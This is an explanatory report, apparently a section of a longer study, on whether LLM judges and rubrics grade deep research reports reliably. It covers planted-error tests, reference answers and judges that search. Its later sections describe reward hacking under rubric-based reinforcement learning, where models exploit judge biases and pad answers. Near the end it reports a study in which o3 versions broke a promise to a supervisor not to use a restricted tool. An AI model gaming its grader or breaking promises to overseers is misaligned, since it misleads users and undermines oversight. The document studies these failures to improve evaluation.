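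The sample needs to include verdicts on which everybody agreed, because people and models may share a mistake. In FinResearchBench II, the 607 items on which at least one analyst contradicted a unanimous panel of judges are the obvious ones to check first, but any shared mistakes would be among the 2,829 items on which all six graders gave the same verdict. If about 10% of those 2,829 verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 400 of them would estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

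If the judges made no more mistakes than ordinary expert graders, and rarely erred on the same answers, benchmark designers could rely on their agreement for routine work. But if the judges were often wrong even when unanimous, adding more of them would make the scores look more certain without making them more accurate.

This method works for a criterion about Anna's deadline, because the IRS rule determines the correct answer. It can't establish whether an analysis is insightful or whether a legal argument deserves 55 points or 70. For criteria like those, Nagl and colleagues treat the grade as a range of plausible expert opinions, and benchmark developers could publish that range beside the average.

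## Do graders notice errors planted in good reports?

A planted error is a fault that a tester puts into a good answer to see whether a grader notices. For example, a tester might change the deadline in a sound memo to Anna from August 2027 to August 2028. The memo would read as well as before and its links would still work, but the wrong date could cost her the tax break. The tester knows which version is better and why, so the test doesn't depend on a vote among graders who may share a mistake. A grader that can tell a correct answer from a plausible one should score the altered memo lower.

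Researchers at Yale and IBM tested whether LLM judges notice errors planted in good reports in *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026). Even the best judges often scored the faulty version at least as high as the sound one. How serious this failure is depends on how the researchers planted the errors and counted the results.

### One changed letter

The benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs. The fault is in a deep research system's logged reasoning in 140 of them, in its use of search and other tools in 132, and in its final report in 200.

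To make a pair, the researchers took a log or report from a capable system, chose one step or passage, and checked that it didn't already contain the fault they wanted to plant. A language model then rewrote only that passage, and had to introduce the fault, keep the text fluent and change nothing else. Software discarded pairs with no real change or with broken formatting. Two annotators with graduate-level training in language technology then checked that the altered version had the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had added no other serious fault. Their verdicts agreed at a kappa of 0.86, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. The original may still contain other errors, but both versions share them.

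One pair comes from a report on crops enriched with selenium. The original says that spraying leaves with selenate is an efficient way to enrich the crops, and the altered version replaces selenate with selenite, a different compound. In another pair, the altered version swaps two citation numbers, so each claim points to the other's source. In a third, it reverses the advice on when to use each of two traffic models.

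Some of the planted faults are more serious than others. In one pair, the fault is "admit" where the grammar requires "admits". A grader who ignores that when scoring a long report has probably done nothing wrong. Faults of expression like this one appear in 30 of the 200 report pairs. The selenium pair may not be clear-cut either, because selenite is also used as a fertilizer, and an agronomist might call the altered sentence unsupported instead of false.

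### A tie counts as a miss

Fourteen models served as judges. Each scored the two versions separately and passed a pair only if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows the share of pairs that seven of them passed when they read the whole log or report.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
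| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 3.8% | 14.5% |

The best results in the whole test were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. These can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from picking a winner at random, because a judge also failed a pair if it scored both versions equally. Ties could easily happen, since the judges gave marks from 1 to 5 on only a few dimensions and the researchers averaged them, so both versions might get 4.25. Another model, Qwen3-32B, passed none of the 140 reasoning pairs. Random picks would have passed about half, so it almost certainly gave most pairs equal scores.

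*Time to REFLECT* doesn't report how many of the misses were ties, which makes a big difference. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 95 of the 200 report pairs. If the other 105 were all ties, it never preferred a faulty report, and half credit for ties would raise its score to 74%. If none were ties, it preferred the faulty report slightly more often than the sound one. In either case, its scores would give a reader no reason to choose the sound report in about half the pairs.

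The ranking of the top judges is also uncertain, because each report score has a margin of error of about 7 points. But the newest and most expensive models had no clear advantage. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, scored higher on reports than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. Faults of fact, evidence or citation matter most for telling a correct answer from a plausible one, and the best judge passed 52% of the 83 report pairs with such faults.

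A pass in REFLECT doesn't prove that the judge found the error. A judge whose scores vary a little from one reading to the next would pass some pairs by luck. The researchers know where each fault is, but they calculate accuracy from the scores alone. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether judges notice outdated documents, credits a judge only if it gives the right reason, because judges in that task often flag a text for the wrong one.

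### Passage by passage

In all 16 comparisons that *Time to REFLECT* reports, the judges did better when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole text. The gains ranged from 3 to 34 points, with a median of about 20. For final reports, the judges also did better when they scored dimensions such as relevance and factual accuracy separately instead of giving one overall mark.

| Judge | Whole report, one mark | Whole report, dimensions | Passage, one mark | Passage, dimensions |
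|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Part of the benefit of separate dimensions may come from breaking ties. In the prompts for whole logs, a single mark from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the average of four marks from 1 to 5 has 17. But that can't be the full explanation, because separate dimensions made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on reasoning logs, and they lowered Qwen3-32B's pass rate from 34% to 21% when it judged those logs step by step.

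The gain from short passages comes from the step-by-step test, where the judge sees the log so far and one candidate step, which the researchers have altered. Someone grading a real report doesn't know which passages contain errors, so they would have to score every passage, perhaps forty of them, and each false alarm on a sound passage would lower the score of a good report. REFLECT doesn't measure how often such false alarms would happen.

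Judges also caught some faults better when they read the whole report. One was drifting off the subject. In a report on what leads Ethiopian universities to adopt digital teaching, a claim that the pandemic revealed a need for institutions to be ready was replaced with a claim that badly designed learning software overloads students. The new claim is a reasonable remark about online teaching, and only a reader with the question in mind would see that it is off the subject. Another such fault was shallow reflection, where a system restates its task in the log instead of working out what evidence is missing. Missing evidence and gaps in coverage were easier to catch in a single passage, so a careful grader would probably need to read the report both as a whole and passage by passage.

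### Damage by degrees

Another way to test a grader is to make an answer steadily worse and check whether its score falls each time. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 questions people had typed into Google and short answers from Wikipedia. Software wrote five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed, and each version kept the errors of the one before. In an answer about American independence, the first error moves the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The next changes the year to 1781, and the last says the colonies escaped Spanish rule.

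Six LLM judges scored every version with access to the correct answer. The researchers also tested software that splits an answer into claims and checks each one, as the third view recommends. They then correlated the scores with the level of damage, where −1 would mean that scores always fell as damage rose. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.74 for the judges and from −0.82 to −0.87 for the claim-splitting methods. Llama 3.3 70B was used in both groups, which allows a fairer comparison. Its correlation was −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it split the answers for a second model to check.

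This supports checking small pieces, but the design favors that method. The researchers measure damage by the number of facts they changed, and claim-splitting software also counts facts. A judge may reasonably give some facts more weight than others. The example question asked whom the United States won its independence from, and the first four versions correctly answer "British", while the last gets it wrong. A judge that scored mainly on the answer to the question could reasonably keep its score high until the last version, but its correlation would be lower as a result. The answers were also only a few sentences long, and the experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper that used much weaker judges than today's.

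### Choosing between real reports

Planted errors are small by design, whereas reports from different systems answering the same question differ throughout. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected such reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* and asked judges to pick the best one in each comparison. Of the 331 comparisons, 160 are between two reports and the rest are among three or four. The reports in each comparison differ in length by no more than 10%, so a judge can't succeed just by choosing the longest.

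When shown two reports side by side, GPT-4.1 chose the right one 92% of the time, Kimi K2 88% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 82%. Guessing would give 50%. When judges instead scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by 25 points on average, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 81% to 52.5%. The judges' scores clustered at 80 and 85 out of 100, which produced many ties. This makes it more likely that ties also explain many of the misses in REFLECT, where judges were also most accurate when they compared two versions directly and reasoned before answering. However, changing the order of the reports in a direct comparison moved accuracy by as much as 7 points.

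But "the right one" means something weaker here than in a test with planted errors. The researchers used questions and grading methods from two earlier benchmarks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini score the reports against rubrics to produce the first labels. Three annotators with doctorates or in doctoral programs then ranked the reports. They agreed on 63% of cases at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. Liu and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by saying that people checked every label and that the two main labeling models weren't among the judges tested. However, GPT-4.1, which came first on pairs, had helped score some of the reports at an early stage.

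The labels affect how to read the judges' mistakes. In a sample of 52 wrong verdicts, 63.5% came from judges using criteria other than the rubric's. One question was whether small language models learn better from rewards or from a larger model's output. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why the second method works better. The report with the higher score did this, but its 21 references led to only two sources. All three judges preferred the other report, which had 32 separate references and experimental results, and an expert might well agree with them.

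Other mistakes were plainly the judges' own. Two reports on Chinese films gave the box office of *Nezha 2* as 154.46 *yi* yuan, or about $2.1 billion. The figure is real, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it a fabrication in one report and didn't object to it in the other. They lacked information about the film's record and misread *yi*, which means 100 million, as a billion. In another case, Gemini preferred a report with no references because of its precise details, such as a "60.82% power reduction", despite flagging the citations as possibly fake.

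### Marking a question the judge can't answer

The judges went wrong on *Nezha 2* because they lacked a fact. The same could happen with Anna's altered memo, since a judge without the residence rule has little to assess besides the prose. This is a serious problem for benchmarks because they tend to use questions that the best systems find hard, and the judge usually has no more information than those systems.

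*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models agree with people when marking answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then marked the same answers, with and without a human-written reference. The table gives their agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, split by whether the model doing the marking had answered the question correctly itself.

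| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

On questions they couldn't answer, the judges did little better than chance without a reference, but a reference brought them to about the level they reached on the other questions. With a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was even higher on the questions it couldn't answer, perhaps because kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so it is safest to compare the two columns for the same questions. A judge's own answer was no substitute for a supplied reference. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its kappa on the questions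 it couldn't answer was 0.13.

The reference has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given a human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with one altered to make it wrong. A reference from an unrelated question did no such harm. GPT-4o's own answers worked nearly as well as the human ones (0.61) once people had confirmed that they were correct, so an expert may only need to check a reference, not write it. The check is still necessary, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

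A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers to short factual questions with other names or terms and told 13 judges to mark only by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. This could matter whenever a fact changes: a judge whose training data names Alex Chriss as PayPal's CEO might reject the answer "Enrique Lores" even with the current name in the key. Lee and colleagues conclude that a larger model doesn't solve the problem, but GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on each of their four datasets, so newer judges may have largely overcome it. Overruling the reference can also be right, as in *No Free Labels*, where some judges recognized that a reference was wrong and correctly accepted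 an answer that contradicted it.

A single reference answer can also mislead a judge grading a long report. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many. In one test with 500 pairs, a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.92 with the reference answer, 0.85 with relevant background knowledge and 0.65 with neither. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty answers the judge catches and the share of sound answers it passes. Some of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it. On 310 summaries, by contrast, a reference led the judge to object to more of the correct sentences, although the increase was within the noise under one of two scoring rules. A judge given one model memo for Anna might likewise mark down a good memo for differing from it.

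### Letting the judge search

A judge without a reference answer could look the facts up. One search would probably have settled the *Nezha 2* figure, and opening the two links would expose the swapped citations. Evidence that searching helps is scarcer than one might expect. Gharsallah and colleagues describe a 2023 benchmark, FELM, in which GPT-4 judges consistently caught more errors in ChatGPT's answers when given retrieved material, but remained far from reliable.

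Some benchmarks already use judges that search the web. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about pancreatic cancer, splits each answer into claims and has GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check them online. This check is meant to catch mistakes that no rubric lists, such as one model's description of Abraxane, a chemotherapy drug, as a targeted therapy. A claim counts as an error only if both judges reject it, which protects correct claims but lets an error through whenever either judge misses it. A judge that searches can also be misled by the same pages as the system it grades, as both would be by the outdated page on PayPal's website that names the wrong CEO.

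### Planted errors and natural ones

Natural errors may be harder for a judge to catch than planted ones. A language model that plants an error writes a claim it would rate as false, so a similar model has a fair chance of catching it. A deep research system's own mistakes are usually claims that its underlying model would rate as plausible, and a judge with similar training may rate them the same way. Gharsallah and colleagues report that BUMP, a 2023 benchmark of faulty summaries, uses only errors written by people because model-written errors were systematically different. In their own blind comparison, two evaluators rarely preferred an expert's errors to the software's, but they looked at only 20 questions.

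Planted errors can also leave visible traces. One pair in REFLECT adds an invented statistic about taxpayers who miscalculate their tax rate, but the new sentence splits the phrase "U.S. federal taxes" in two. A judge could lower the score for the broken grammar without doubting the statistic. On the other hand, a bad report in real use often has several faults, which gives a judge more chances to notice a problem.

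The judges in these studies are also out of date. REFLECT's newest judges are from the first half of 2026, and it didn't test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models Epoch AI compared in November. It also doesn't report how often a specialist who read the whole report would notice the same faults, so there is no human score to compare with the 47.5% pass rate.

A better test would start with errors that professionals have found in real reports. Each professional would correct the error and change nothing else, giving a pair of reports that differ only in a natural error. The testers would add planted errors and harmless rewordings, then test current judges with no help, with an expert's reference, and with web search. A judge would pass only if it identified the error, and the testers would count ties and false alarms separately. Specialists would take the same test. With 400 natural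 errors, the margin of error for each judge would be about 5 percentage points. If a judge with search found nearly as many natural errors as the specialists and did not flag the rewordings, benchmark authors could use it for questions that have no answer key. If it did well only on the planted errors, they would still need an expert to write or check a reference for each question.

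## Do scores keep their meaning once systems are trained on them?

Developers now use rubrics and LLM judges to train systems as well as to test them. They train by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A grading mistake in a benchmark affects only the score, but a mistake in training can change what the system writes. If Anna's rubric has no penalty for inventing tax forms, a system trained on it may keep inventing them.

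Rubric scores may become less meaningful once systems are trained on them. This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Supporters of training on rubrics reply that a rubric may be the best training signal available for questions without an answer key.

### How a score becomes a habit

Most of the studies in this section train models in the same way:

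1. The model writes between 4 and 16 answers to one question.
2. An LLM judge marks each answer against the rubric, and software calculates the score.
3. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.
5. It repeats this with other questions, usually for hundreds of steps.

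Suppose Anna's rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and no penalties. The model writes four short memos and four long ones, and one claim in ten is false in the short memos and in the long ones.

| | Short memo | Long memo |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 60 |
| False claims | 2 | 6 |
| Criteria met | 10 | 14 |
| Score | 50% | 70% |
| Result of step 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Score if a false claim costs one criterion | 40% | 40% |
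| Score if a false claim costs two criteria | 30% | 10% |

Without penalties, the model learns to write the long memo, which has three times as many false claims. The long memo loses only if the penalty for each false claim is larger than the credit for one criterion. The result of step 3 would still be +1 if the long memos had scored just 51%, so training can amplify a very small advantage.

If all of a model's answers to a question get the same score, the model learns nothing from the rubric. Late in one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers met every criterion for 41% of the questions.

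### Research plans that experts preferred

The best evidence for training on rubrics comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used software to extract research goals from published papers, with ten criteria for each goal. They then trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model to grade them.

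Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans a model wrote before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Its plan won 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. The grader was poor at judging cost and effort, which may explain why the trained model's plans were more complicated.

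Goel and colleagues penalized plans of more than 750 words, because early experiments had produced much longer ones. They also used the model from step 100 of training. After about step 120, the training grader's scores kept rising, but those of a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rose as fast. The 70% result therefore supports rubric training with a length limit and a second judge to decide when to stop. It is weaker evidence about training without those safeguards.

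The experts' consensus and the majority verdict of three leading models agreed at a kappa of only 0.297. Automated grading can apparently be unreliable on single plans but still useful over thousands, as long as its errors don't all favor the same kind of plan.

### Researching the criteria first

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the criteria by having an AI agent research each question before any grading. The agent collects facts, constraints and common mistakes, then turns them into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. They trained a small model on about 1,000 questions, using criteria researched by GPT-5 or Gemini. For comparison, they also trained it on rubrics from existing datasets.

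| Benchmark | Before rubric training | Existing rubrics | GPT-5's criteria | Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 69.9 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.4 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| LocalSearchBench | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 40.0 |
| GPQA | 50.8 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.8 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| MMLU | 81.8 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 |

On the first three benchmarks, which test research tasks, the best version beat the strongest competing model by 3.8, 3.2 and 2.9 points. But on the first two, training on GPT-5's researched criteria scored only about half a point higher than training on the existing rubrics, so most of the gain came from rubric training in general. All three research benchmarks also reward covering a list of criteria, which the model was trained to do. The last three benchmarks have answer keys, so their scores depend less on the training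 method. The model trained on Gemini's criteria improved on all three of these.

### Gains that only the training judge sees

In other experiments, the training score and independent measures diverged. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with answers graded by either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as marking a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it.

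*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from the judge used in training and from a stronger judge rose together at first. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score then peaked at 31% and declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

These results alone don't prove that a flaw in the judge caused the decline. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the cause directly by giving a judge a known bias. In six of eight setups, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its score without the bonus from that bias stalled or fell. A model trained with a bias toward answers that praised themselves scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians.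 The untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained without the added bias scored 47.4.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers to 500 medical questions before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. Using the rubric, the panel of three leading models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

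About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, as in the invented example of Anna's memos, because they made more claims, not because a larger share was false.

The panel's instructions may have exaggerated the reversal, because the judges had to count false claims and favor a short, accurate answer over a long list with several errors. A client who wants broad coverage might choose differently. The judges were also all models, whereas the experts who preferred the trained model's research plans were people.

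*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a small model on criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of its training, though a model still applied them. Training raised the small model's rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria for that case. One criterion prohibited burying the advice to seek care, which is the same fault as hiding Anna's deadline in a footnote.

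The same study did not find harm in every field. Two judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's creative writing, and they disagreed about science. The untrained medical model also benefited from giving cautious answers that left out most of what the full rubric covered.

### Is length to blame?

Sharma and colleagues suspected that longer reports score higher because they meet more criteria, not because judges reward length itself, and later evidence supports them. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that length and score correlated at 0.60 to 0.74 among answers to the same question. But a group of models that wrote about 520 characters per answer scored 0.868 on average, no higher than the 0.875 of a group that wrote 230. These answers were very short, so the result may not hold for full reports.

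Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer, either. With the reward in *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364. (A token is a word or part of one.)

Some benchmarks now subtract points for length. According to *MDIA* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench based on clinicians' chats, deducts 0.0000294 from a maximum score of 1 for each character beyond 2,000. An answer of 5,000 characters loses about 9 points out of 100, and one of 10,000 loses about 24. This discourages padding, but the deduction is the same for a useful warning as for a false claim of the same length.

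Shortening answers also failed to fix the problem in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Halving the length limit during training made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on the physicians' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, so that an answer earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, raised the score to 34.9. When the points for each criterion are simply added up, a model can make up for missing the crucial advice by meeting several easy criteria.

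### A model that follows its grader

Even a well-designed rubric can't show whether a model is trying to help the user or to please the grader, because both aims can lead to the same answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated these aims by changing what the model believed its grader wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

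They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often each copy broke its promise:

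| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also generally followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style more than earlier ones did. The researchers didn't test research reports or rubric training, and o3 is an old model, so the result doesn't show that today's deep research systems behave this way. It is still a reason for testers to use graders that differ from those used in training.

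### What might keep the score honest

**Penalties for false claims** address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but that team left testing them to future work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added clauses that cancel the credit for a group of criteria if the answer contains a serious fault. Inserting an unnecessary, risky medical test into answers before training barely changed the ordinary reward but lowered the reward with these clauses by 5.8 points. After training, however, the clauses had added only 2.3 points on the physicians' criteria, which is within the variation between runs. Penalties also work only if the judge detects the false claim, and judges often miss errors in otherwise good reports.

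**Changing the criteria during training.** Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Late in training on science questions, this raised the average score from the stronger judge from 50.4 to as much as 57.4. But ordinary training had peaked at 67.5, so stopping it at that point would have helped more. Letting the model write new criteria for itself can lower scores. When Mei and colleagues deliberately ran too many rounds of this, a larger model's score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round. One round earlier, the share of answers with nearly full marks or none had risen, which was a warning sign.

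**Testing with a separate judge** helped Goel and colleagues decide when to stop training. But a second judge with the same rubric misses whatever the rubric omits, as the reversal in medicine shows. The second judge should use different criteria or none, and preferably come from a different developer, although leading models still share many errors.

Goel and colleagues had experts compare plans only once, at the end, because of the cost. At 45 minutes each, 100 comparisons take 75 hours and have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. A sample of that size can detect a reversal as large as the one in medicine, but not a gradual decline.

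### A test with experts at more than one stage

Researchers could train two copies of one deep research system on the same questions, scoring both with an ordinary rubric but also deducting points from one copy for claims that its sources don't support. Specialists who hadn't seen the training criteria would then compare reports from the middle and end of training with reports from the untrained system, without knowing which was which. They would also count false claims and important omissions.

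With 400 comparisons for each copy at each stage, the margin of error would be about 5 points. At 45 minutes per comparison, the work would take 1,200 hours, less than half the time spent on ResearchRubrics. Some comparisons should use reports of similar length, to show how much of any preference depends on length.

If the experts' preference for the trained system kept growing along with the ordinary rubric score, the score would have kept its meaning in that setting. If their preference grew only for the copy with penalties, the problem would be what the rubric left out. If their preference fell for both copies while the scores rose, developers would need to stop training earlier and test the result with a different grader.
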